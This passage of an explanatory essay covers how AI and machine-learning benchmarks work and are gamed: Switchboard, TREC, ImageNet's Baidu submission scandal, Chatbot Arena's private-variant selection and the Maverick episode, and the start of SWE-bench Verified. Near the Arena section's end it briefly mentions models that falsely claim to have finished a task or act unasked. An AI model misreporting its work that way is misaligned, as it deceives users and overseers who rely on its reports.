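| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5% |
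| 2021 | IBM | 4.3% |

The 1995 and 2004 figures come from different test recordings. The others come from the set NIST used in 2000, on which the best error rate fell by about 7% a year on average. Liberman had noticed this pattern in many common tasks, where errors fall by a roughly fixed percentage each year, mostly through small improvements, until they approach some limit.

The Switchboard test influenced what speech researchers built. Saon and colleagues name several techniques that were first developed on Switchboard and later became standard. They also report that methods that help on Switchboard generally help on other speech tasks, as a sponsor would hope.

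The later results are harder to interpret. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that Microsoft's system had matched professional transcribers, with an error rate of 5.8% against the transcribers' 5.9%. The Switchboard part of the test has about 21,400 words, so the difference is about 21 words. IBM then ran its own study of human transcribers and concluded, in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), that no system had reached human parity yet.

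By then the answers were no longer hidden, because researchers could get the transcripts from a data distributor and score their own systems. Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) adjusted their system's settings on the test set itself, then checked on two other NIST sets that the system had not just learned the test. *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* describes their 4.3% error rate as practically the limit of the benchmark.

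Errors in the answer key accounted for part of that limit. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) paid a linguist to listen to the recordings again and correct the transcripts. Many of the corrections involved contractions, because NIST's software had changed every "I'm" in the key to "I am". The new key cut the error rate of IBM's 2021 system from about 4.4% to 2.7%, so more than a third of the system's apparent mistakes had come from the key. Further changes to the scoring lowered its error rate to 2.3%, while the two best human transcription services the researchers hired had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%.

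Faria and colleagues also tested commercial products. An older model from IBM's Watson speech service had an error rate of 9.7%, about four times that of IBM's research system. Using the older model, which the researchers chose for technical reasons, exaggerates the gap, but a company's benchmark record can still belong to a system it doesn't sell.

### TREC and what it was worth

Wayne also helped start TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference. In 1990 he asked Donna Harman, a researcher at NIST, to help create a large set of documents for a DARPA programme on searching text. She suggested releasing it to everyone and holding a workshop, and NIST ran the first TREC in 1992. Before that, the largest collection in common use held about 12,000 documents, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010). The first TREC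 had about 750,000.

A TREC test consists of documents, queries and a list of which documents are relevant to each query. One standard measure is average precision. At each relevant document in a system's results, the scorer calculates what share of the results so far are relevant, then averages those shares. If a query has two relevant documents and the system ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75. The system's overall score is the mean of these averages over all queries.

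Scores from different years are hard to compare because the queries change. Rowe and colleagues report that Chris Buckley, Amit Singhal and Mandar Mitra avoided this problem by running each year's methods on the original 1992 collection. Most systems had improved significantly by 1997, and Buckley, Singhal and Mitra's own system, SMART, had improved by 20% to 25% a year on one of the main tasks.

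NIST hired Rowe and colleagues at RTI International, a research institute, to estimate whether TREC had been worth the money. They asked researchers how much TREC's data, methods and workshops were worth to them, and got 93 replies from the United States. From 1991 to 2009, TREC cost about $30 million, including what participants spent on using it. The respondents' organisations gained about $105 million, or $153 million if other American organisations benefited at similar rates. After discounting by 7% a year, each dollar spent had returned $3.35 on the first estimate and $5.07 on the second.

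I would not lean hard on either number.

People who use a free public service may overstate its value when its owner asks, and nobody can observe how search research would have gone without TREC. But the ratios leave out any benefit to ordinary people using search engines. The surveyed researchers credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, but that is a guess about a complicated history. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving the field but told RTI that it had mattered less to web search since the early 2000s, when its document sets fell behind those the search companies were using.

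How developers used TREC shows its influence on them more clearly. Of the 93 American respondents, 91 had used its test collections and 13 had cited its papers in patent filings. The workshops also encouraged teams to discuss what had failed, which companies rarely do in public. NIST held the 33rd conference in November 2024, according to its *Impact* page.

### ImageNet and the 2012 result

ImageNet brought the common task method to photographs on a large scale. It is a collection of about 14 million images that online workers sorted into nearly 22,000 categories. From 2010, university researchers used part of it for an annual contest, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. The contest had 1,000 categories and more than 1.4 million images, compared with 20 categories and about 20,000 images in an earlier contest, PASCAL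 VOC.

Teams trained their systems on about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The organisers collected new test photographs that were not in the published collection, gave them to the teams without labels and scored the answers on a server. The test set had 150,000 images in 2010, according to *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), and 100,000 by 2015.

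The main metric was the top-5 error rate. A system names five categories for each photograph and makes an error only if the correct label is not among them. Allowing five guesses is more forgiving than allowing one, because many photographs contain several objects but have only one label. If a picture of a dog beside a bicycle is labeled "bicycle", a system that lists "dog" first and "bicycle" second still gets it right.

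*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives these winning scores:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A system without deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

AlexNet, from the University of Toronto, was a deep neural network, a model with many layers that learns from examples which visual features matter. Earlier systems relied mainly on features that people had designed by hand. AlexNet's error rate was about 40% lower than that of the winner two years earlier, though the comparison is a little rough because the organisers had since changed some of the categories. Every later winner in the table was also a deep neural network.

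Companies invested heavily in the same approach. Baidu, the Chinese search company, built a supercomputer just for deep learning, and *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) presented the company's ImageNet score as its main result. Microsoft and Google were also competing for the lowest error rate. Chen and colleagues credit ImageNet with speeding up the adoption of deep learning. The 2012 result was so persuasive partly because everyone had the same labelled photographs for training, so sceptics could not attribute AlexNet's lead to better pictures.

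ImageNet was only partly responsible for starting the shift to deep networks. Saon and colleagues trace speech researchers' move to a 2011 paper, published a year before AlexNet, which reported large gains on Switchboard. Image recognition researchers would probably have adopted neural networks soon even without ImageNet. ImageNet supplied enough labelled photographs to train a large network and a public contest in which it could beat the established methods, and the effects of the two are difficult to separate.

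The organisers retired the ImageNet classification contest after 2017. A person who has practised the task makes errors on about 5% of images, and by then the winning system made fewer than half as many.

### Baidu's 200 submissions

Teams could submit results to ImageNet's test server between the annual contests, and in early 2015 three companies were competing there for the lowest error rate. Microsoft reported 4.94% on February 6, Google reported 4.8% five days later, and Baidu reported 4.58% in May, according to AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015). All three rates were below the usual estimate of human error.

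The server's upload page limited users to two submissions per week. On May 19, ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had got around the limit by creating several accounts. In a second notice, on June 2, ImageNet (2015) named Baidu. Its team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28 and May 13, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

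The organisers gave two reasons why extra submissions inflate a score. A team can submit many nearly identical systems and report the one that happens to do best. It can also use the test results to decide what to work on next, so that its research gradually fits the particular photographs in the test.

The first kind of advantage, from picking the best of many submissions, can be roughly estimated. On 100,000 images, chance moves an error rate near 4.6% by about 0.07 percentage points either way. If a team submits 200 equally good systems whose mistakes are independent, the luckiest will appear nearly 0.2 points better than it really is, which is close to Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. But versions of one system make mostly the same mistakes, so the real advantage was probably smaller. The second kind of advantage is harder to estimate, and the organisers declined to review any team's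 results, to stay neutral. Some companies later used selection in a similar way on Arena, testing private variants of a model before choosing which to publish.

The organisers told Baidu that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked it to stay off the server and out of the contest for 12 months. News reports called this a ban. Baidu's team apologised for a "mistake" and added a note to its paper. After an internal inquiry, the company announced that a team leader had told junior engineers to break the limit and that it had dismissed him. It also introduced staff training and set up a scientific advisory board.

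Ren Wu, the dismissed leader, denied cheating. He told AIwire that the limit applied to each person, so his paper's five authors could have made about 260 submissions. The wording on the upload page is ambiguous and allows that reading, but the team's actions don't fit it. Five people would have needed only five accounts, but the team used 30. It also made 40 submissions in five days, far more than the ten a week that Wu's reading would allow. Wu admitted that his team had twice gone over ten a week and called that a mistake.

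The organisers had no legal power over Baidu. They could only exclude it and tell other researchers why, but the company cared enough about its standing to dismiss a senior scientist. The limit was easy to evade because the server counted submissions by account and anyone could open another.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, had proposed a technical remedy that February, while Baidu's team was still submitting. Their leaderboard reveals a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so a team learns little from small changes. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that opening a new account for every submission can defeat this too, since a new account has no previous best. It also calculates that guaranteeing scores accurate to within one percentage point takes about a million test examples. That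 is a worst case, and Blum and Hardt found that the method worked well on submissions from a real competition, but the top companies on ImageNet were only a few tenths of a point apart.

### New photographs for an old test

Even teams that obeyed the limit could together have made the test less reliable. Researchers spent years keeping the ideas that did well on ImageNet and dropping those that didn't. Some of the ideas they kept might have suited only ImageNet's particular test photographs, in which case part of the progress in the table would not carry over to other photographs.

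In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. The models were less accurate on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

The models that did better on the old photographs mostly did better on the new ones too, so most of the improvement was real. If the gains had come from years of reuse, with designers keeping choices that happened to suit the old photographs, the leading models should have lost their lead on the new ones and the ranking should have changed much more. A simpler explanation for the general fall in accuracy is that the new photographs were slightly harder. The ImageNot experiment described earlier, which used a dataset that differed much more from the original, gave a similar result.

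This makes ImageNet's rankings more trustworthy than claims that models beat humans on it. ResNet's error rate of 3.57% was lower than the human estimate of about 5% on one set of photographs. ResNet would make more errors on another set, and people might too, so a fair comparison would require testing both on the new set.

### What fixed training data prevented

Fixed training data stopped a team from winning just because it had more or better-chosen examples. Tüske and colleagues' speech results show how much extra data can help. With 300 hours of training recordings, their best system had an error rate of 5.0% on Switchboard and 10.0% on CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives. With 2,000 hours, mostly the same methods, and larger models, the rates were 4.3% and 6.8%. Speech researchers could allow for differences in training data because papers stated which public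 recordings each system had used.

ImageNet also gave every team the same photographs to train on for the test task. But Baidu could buy a bigger computer than a university could, and Wu credited his Baidu team's success to computing power.

Language-model benchmarks usually supply only the test questions, as Chen and colleagues note, and developers choose their own training data. A good argument for this is that choosing data is a large part of building a useful model, and customers want to know how well the finished product works. But a high score can then come from a better method, more data or more practice at that type of question. Organisers can restore some of the earlier equality with the equal-practice remedy described above, also called tune-before-test.

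## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by public vote

Arena, the leaderboard Sam Altman mentioned in his "code red" memo, ranks chatbots by public vote rather than with an answer key like those of Switchboard and ImageNet. People often ask chatbots for things like "help me apologise to my sister", and nobody can write an answer key for such a request. Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It is now a company that sells services to some of the developers it ranks.

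### From a vote to a rating

In what Arena calls a battle, a visitor types a prompt and two models answer it side by side with their names hidden. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and the site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site draws a new pair of models after each vote, and only votes cast while the names are hidden affect the ranking. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but those votes don't count, which makes it harder for a company's fans to push its models up the ranking.

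Arena originally used Elo ratings but now uses a Bradley–Terry fit, which can compare models that have never been paired in a battle. If model A beats B in 60% of battles and B beats C in 60%, the fit multiplies the odds (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25) and predicts that A would beat C about 69% of the time.

A model can win votes with longer answers or neater formatting as well as with better content. Arena's "style control" option accounts for length and formatting when calculating ratings, to estimate how the models would compare if their answers were alike in both. Arena has published the code that turns votes into ratings, so outsiders can check the calculation on the votes it releases.

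LMSys, the research collective that first ran Chatbot Arena, moved it to a separate website in September 2024, saying in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) that it wanted to give the project more independence. In April 2025 the Berkeley team turned the project into a company called LMArena, which had about a million visitors a month, according to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. The company shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. The company says that by June it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

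### The top of the ranking in November 2026

*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists these models at the top of the text leaderboard for November 16–22, 2026. "High" and "Max" are settings for how much computation a model uses to answer.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Score | Error margin | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1527 | ±10 | 4,262 |
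| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1520 | ±5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | Google | 1513 | ±9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1511 | ±6 | 16,158 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1506 | ±6 | 18,286 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1504 | ±4 | 45,315 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1503 | ±9 | 5,216 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1503 | ±3 | 84,188 |
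| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1503 | ±5 | 22,408 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1501 | ±4 | 64,074 |

Carbon, in first place, leads second-place Argon by 7 points and tenth-place Opus 4.7 by 26. By the rating formula given earlier, it should win about 51% of its battles against Argon and 54% against Opus 4.7. Most people who compared the first and tenth models a few times would not notice which was ahead.

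The ranks are even less certain than the scores. Since November 2025, Arena has published a "rank spread" for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole error range lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose range reaches above the bottom of its own. Neon's range runs from 1504 to 1522. No other model's range lies wholly above that, so Neon could be first, but the ranges of all nine other models in the table reach above 1504, so it could also be tenth or lower. 杨 (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* that Google had taken the top three places. Google does hold those places in the published order, but the votes do not establish that Neon belongs in third.

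A tie on this board does not mean that two models are equally useful. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same text score as Opus 4.6, a much older Anthropic model, but it led by a wide margin in Arena's separate ranking of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. OpenAI had no model in the top ten for text but had one in fifth place for web development. Votes on ordinary conversations may no longer distinguish between models that differ a lot on harder work.

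### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Meta's press release highlighted an Arena score of 1417, which put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a copy of a report from The Verge. Researchers then noticed in the fine print that Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version" rather than the model it released.

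The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* that the experimental version dropped from second to fifth with style control on. The length and formatting of its answers had therefore won it some of its votes.

In an April 8 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the submitted model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". Arena publicly released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to change its policy and added the downloadable version to the site. That version ranked 32nd, below OpenAI's GPT-4o and other models, most of which had been out for some time, according to *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

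Voters did prefer the experimental version's answers, but nobody could download that version. Meta had prepared specifically for the test and then used the result to advertise a different model. We can't tell from this episode whether the experimental version was worse than the public one at other things, since Meta may have sacrificed only brevity to please voters.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

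Soon afterwards, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's own practices favoured a few large companies. They combined records of 2 million battles with the leaderboard's history from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 battles and recorded how each model identified itself.

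Eight of the thirteen authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs, and Cohere had its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and say they began looking into Arena because one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles. The other five authors worked at universities and the Allen Institute for AI. Because Cohere competes on the leaderboard, the paper's claims need checking, and some can be compared with figures that Arena itself published.

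Singh and colleagues' best-known finding is that developers could enter several unreleased variants of a model under code names, see the scores and publish only the score of the one they released. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large laboratories tested more because they built more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count four unreleased Cohere models on the main board, which they say they submitted as experiments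 for the paper, and none before that.

Both accounts could be true if everyone had the same permission but only some developers knew how to use it. LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test several variants, which suggests the existing policy had not made this clear.

Battles also give developers data. A developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt that visitors send to it, while a developer whose model is hosted by someone else might get only 20%, and only on request. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models combined, and 8.9% to 41 models with fully open-source licences.

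LMArena objected that open models' share was 40.9%, not 8.8%, because the paper had left out open-weight models such as Llama. But the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides mostly disagree about which models to call open. LMArena did not dispute that some companies' models appear far more often than others. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while Reka, a small developer, never got above 3.3%. LMArena explained that it shows new and highly rated models more often because visitors want to try them. This is sensible for a popular website, but it gives the leading developers more data to learn from.

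To test how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
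|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model more than doubled its win rate on Arena-style prompts but got slightly worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. We would expect this pattern from training on the test task.

LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result isn't reliable evidence about Arena itself. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect. If the gain carried over to human voters, it would be about 200 rating points, eight times the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026. A large developer that already has millions of its own users' conversations would surely gain much less. But Arena's team built ArenaHard to predict Arena rankings, and Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two. Arena data probably helps on Arena too, though by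 less.

LMArena has also argued that models can't prepare for its prompts because about 70% of them are new each month, but that leaves around 30% that are not. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts in their December 2024 sample reappeared word for word in January. Knowing what kinds of things people ask also helps a developer prepare, even without exact repeats.

The final complaint is about retired models. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found another 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles. Retiring models can distort ratings because the mix of prompts changes over time. Russian prompts, for instance, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model with excellent Russian that Arena retired in 2023 would keep a rating based mostly on English, and the ratings of every model it had played would still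 reflect those battles.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of removing a model, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first kind and only 20% on the second. Removing D halfway through, just as the second kind became common, changed the final order of the models. They chose the win rates to show the problem, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how far off Arena's real rankings were. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

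### How much can a developer gain by picking its best score?

If a company tests 27 variants that voters like equally well and publishes the highest score, luck will make that score too high, as with Baidu's extra submissions to ImageNet. We can estimate by how much.

With n votes in evenly matched battles, the standard error of a model's share of wins is 0.5/√n. Near an even match, one percentage point in that share is worth about 7 rating points. So, roughly,

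standard error of the rating = 347 / √n

For Neon's 5,555 votes this gives 4.7 points, or a 95% margin of about ±9, which matches the margin in the table above.

The highest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean. If each variant gets 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points and the published score will be about 13 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, it will be about 22 points too high. On the November 2026 leaderboard, an extra 13 points would lift the seventh-placed model to third.

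This estimate is much closer to Arena's account than to its critics'. LMArena calculated a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes, where the formula gives 14. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena pointed out that those numbers depend on how different the researchers chose to make the variants. The simulated variants also differed in true quality, so part of the gain came from finding a model that voters really preferred.

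"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a test on the live site, in which two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the error margins overlapped, and the 17-point gap is indeed ordinary noise, only slightly more than one standard error of the difference. But a company that publishes only the better of two scores benefits from that noise, in this case by moving ahead of four other models.

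Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other. LMArena considers it a benefit that developers can select the higher-scoring version, because a good test should help them find their best model. The benefit is smaller if Arena's voters want different things from other users.

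After a company has chosen its variant, new votes gradually correct the part of its score that came from luck, because there is no reason for the same luck to recur. If Arena pools old and new votes, an excess of 13 points from 3,000 private votes falls to 6.5 after 3,000 more votes and to 1.3 after 27,000 more. ImageNet's test photographs stayed the same, so waiting would never have corrected Baidu's score.

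The scores of recent leaders have fallen slightly, as expected. Going by the debut scores that 杨 gives, Gemini 4 Argon fell from 1525 when it first took the lead in autumn 2026 to 1520 by late November, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 1509 to 1506. Falls this small could also be due to chance.

Luck of this size probably can't explain Maverick's fall from second place to 32nd. Meta had customised the second-place version to appeal to voters, and new votes on it would only have confirmed that voters liked it.

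### What Arena changed

The table compares Singh and colleagues' five recommendations with the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as it stood in October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted. Developers get private results and can withdraw an unreleased model |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted. Developers may test several, as far as capacity allows |
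| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. Arena may retire a model that is unavailable, has a newer version, or has cheaper and better rivals |
| Show models more often when their ratings are still uncertain | Partly adopted. Public models usually have equal chances, but Arena makes exceptions for accuracy and visitors' experience |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

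Arena chose to correct selected scores rather than stop the selection. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. In its 2025 reply, the company had promised this only for developers that tested more than ten variants at once, and had set the threshold at 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers all developers but gives no number. The number matters because if Arena pools 2,000 new votes with 3,000 old ones, about 8 of the 13 excess points would remain. Starting again from zero at release would remove the excess completely, but would leave the model without a precise score for a few days.

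The rules are stricter about testing one version of a model and releasing another, as happened with Maverick. A developer that wants a score on launch day, before the model is available elsewhere, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must make the model public within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. Arena also won't stop testing a public model once it has started, so a developer can't remove a disappointing score after release.

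Arena says it reweights votes so that ratings stay unbiased however often each model appears. Reweighting can correct for uneven numbers of battles, but it can't show how a retired model would have done on prompts that people started submitting later, and it doesn't address the extra data that popular models collect.

### Entering nearly the same model twice

Even if Arena published every private score, a company could still gain by releasing several nearly identical models, according to Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*.

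If two companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If one company also enters an identical copy of its model, its chance rises to two in three, even though voters' preferences haven't changed. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect, because the extra entry gives the company another chance to get lucky.

Every other model also has to play against the copy, which could help or hurt the copy's owner. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect is small, at most proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes for each pair of models. So copying helps the owner whenever a model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of being first. With unlimited votes, luck would not affect the ranking, but Arena typically has only tens or hundreds of votes per pair, and when they wrote, the first-ranked model beat the twentieth in only 58% of battles.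 In simulations based on Arena data, some models rose substantially in the ranking with one or a few copies.

The proof assumes that all voters share the same preferences and vote exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Copying therefore works even when the rating method is the right one for the data, so a better statistical fit would not prevent it.

Hays and colleagues propose that each company should rank its own models before Arena does. If the votes produce a different order, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. For example, a company enters copies X and Y and ranks X first. If X scores 1500 and Y scores 1510, both get 1500. If X scores 1510 and Y scores 1500, the scores stand. Either way, X keeps the score from its own votes, and a lucky score for Y can't raise the company's top score.

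The method's weakness is that it relies on companies knowing which of their models is better. If a company ranked a 1480-point model above a 1500-point one, both would be listed at 1480. In the researchers' simulations, the method still made the overall ranking more accurate when companies made some mistakes. Arena's published policy does not include this method.

The leaderboard already includes many closely related models. In November 2026 three companies held all ten top places, with six models from Anthropic, three from Google and one from Meta. These are separate products with different prices, and companies have ordinary reasons to sell more than one. But releasing several models with nearly equal ratings also gives a company several chances at a high place, whether or not it released them for that reason.

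### Who pays for the leaderboard

Voting is free, and for its first two years the project had no paid products. In September 2025 it introduced AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other businesses detailed reports on how Arena users respond to their models. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that customers pay based on the number of battles, votes and prompts they use.

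The company's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, grew from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) notes that customers pay for what they use, so the $100 million is not guaranteed income. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), an announcement by Cooley, the company's law firm. In October they valued it at $3.1 billion.

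Arena needs business from the companies it ranks, which creates a risk that it will favor good customers. The companies at the top of its ranking are the kind of customers it wants. NIST, the government agency that ran TREC, did not need business from the participants.

Arena responds that it can't decide who wins. Voters don't know which model they are judging, only anonymous votes count, the rating code is public, and all models go through the same process. Arena also has a strong commercial reason to be honest. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* points out that Arena depends on its public ranking more than rivals such as Surge AI and Mercor, which mainly sell other things. If developers stopped believing the ranking, they would have little reason to pay for private access to the same voters.

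These are good reasons to doubt that Arena sells places on the leaderboard, and none of the evidence from Singh and colleagues suggests that it does. But outsiders can check only some of these reasons. Arena releases only a fraction of its votes and does not publish the results of private tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether paying customers' models appear more often or how many variants each company tried.

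Arena runs a test and also sells what amounts to practice for it, which would be a problem even if everyone involved were perfectly honest. It charges by the battle and gives developers conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says it competes "for the same dollar" as companies that sell human feedback for that purpose. Singh and colleagues complained that a few favoured companies got more practice than everyone else. Under the new arrangement, any company can pay for more, which is fairer in one way but still favours Google over a university, which can afford less.

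Developers clearly think the ranking is worth this trouble. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web, and Arena had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models by April 2025. Arena told its users in January 2026 that laboratories needed "actionable feedback" on how to improve. Some of that feedback must lead to better products, since many voters are ordinary users with ordinary requests, but some may only help developers win votes.

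In October 2026, Arena began ranking models on alignment as well. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that the new ranking measures whether models do things nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. OpenAI's models took several of the top places, and Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. Arena said in its funding announcement that the world needed a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use, and that it was taking on that role. Public votes may be less useful for this than for comparing the writing in two emails, because a person who has asked a model to fix a program may not find out for weeks that it only claimed to have done so.

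## SWE-bench: a coding test that the industry adopted and then dropped

SWE-bench, a benchmark that researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released in 2023, tests whether AI models can repair programs. A computer can check each repair immediately by running tests on it, whereas Arena relies on voters. OpenAI edited the benchmark, and the edited version became the standard measure of AI coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI told other developers to stop using that version and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation less than five months later.

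### From a bug report to a score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users report bugs there in "issues", and programmers submit fixes as "pull requests", which are proposed sets of edits, often with new tests. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and ran without errors.

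Each task takes the model back to the moment before the fix:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood then.
2. It edits the code without seeing the tests or the human programmer's fix.
3. The grader runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. If they now pass, the model has solved the problem in the issue.
4. The grader also runs regression tests, which passed both before and after the human fix, to check that the model hasn't broken anything else.

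The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves. The human fixes average 33 lines, but the model has to find the right place in a project that averages 438,000 lines. The best model in the first paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

This design saves work and is realistic, because programmers had already written both the problems and the tests. But they wrote each test to check one particular fix, not every fix that somebody else might think of, and this caused most of SWE-bench's later trouble.

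### OpenAI edits the test

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a shorter version made with the researchers who created SWE-bench. OpenAI wanted the test for its Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging how dangerous a model is. Under those rules, the ability to do software work unaided counted toward a "Medium" risk level for autonomy. A test that marks correct work as wrong makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

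OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. The issue reported that the library ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the solution to print a particular warning, word for word, but programmers had settled the wording in a discussion the model couldn't see.

OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three of them rated each task, and a single serious complaint removed it. That eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 540 left. GPT-4o, which had scored 16% on the original benchmark, scored 33.2% on those 500.

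Part of the increase could have come from dropping hard tasks along with unfair ones. OpenAI checked this by grouping tasks by difficulty and found that scores had risen within each group. The increase was clearest in the two easiest groups, which had the most tasks.

OpenAI had therefore decided which questions stayed in a test used to score its own models. There is no sign that its choices favoured those models. The reviewers judged the tasks rather than any model's answers, and OpenAI published all their ratings. But the most widely used coding test was no longer purely a third party's work, and when its faults became a problem, a company competing on it was in the best position to announce them.

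### What developers did with it

Developers used SWE-bench Verified as the standard measure of progress in coding. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic put the score beside their other headline results in launch announcements, and that vendors repeated it in sales presentations. It also cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs, which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

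The table gives some of the top reported scores. The last comes from *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming.

| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Original | Claude 2 | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | Original | Best agents on the leaderboard | 20% |
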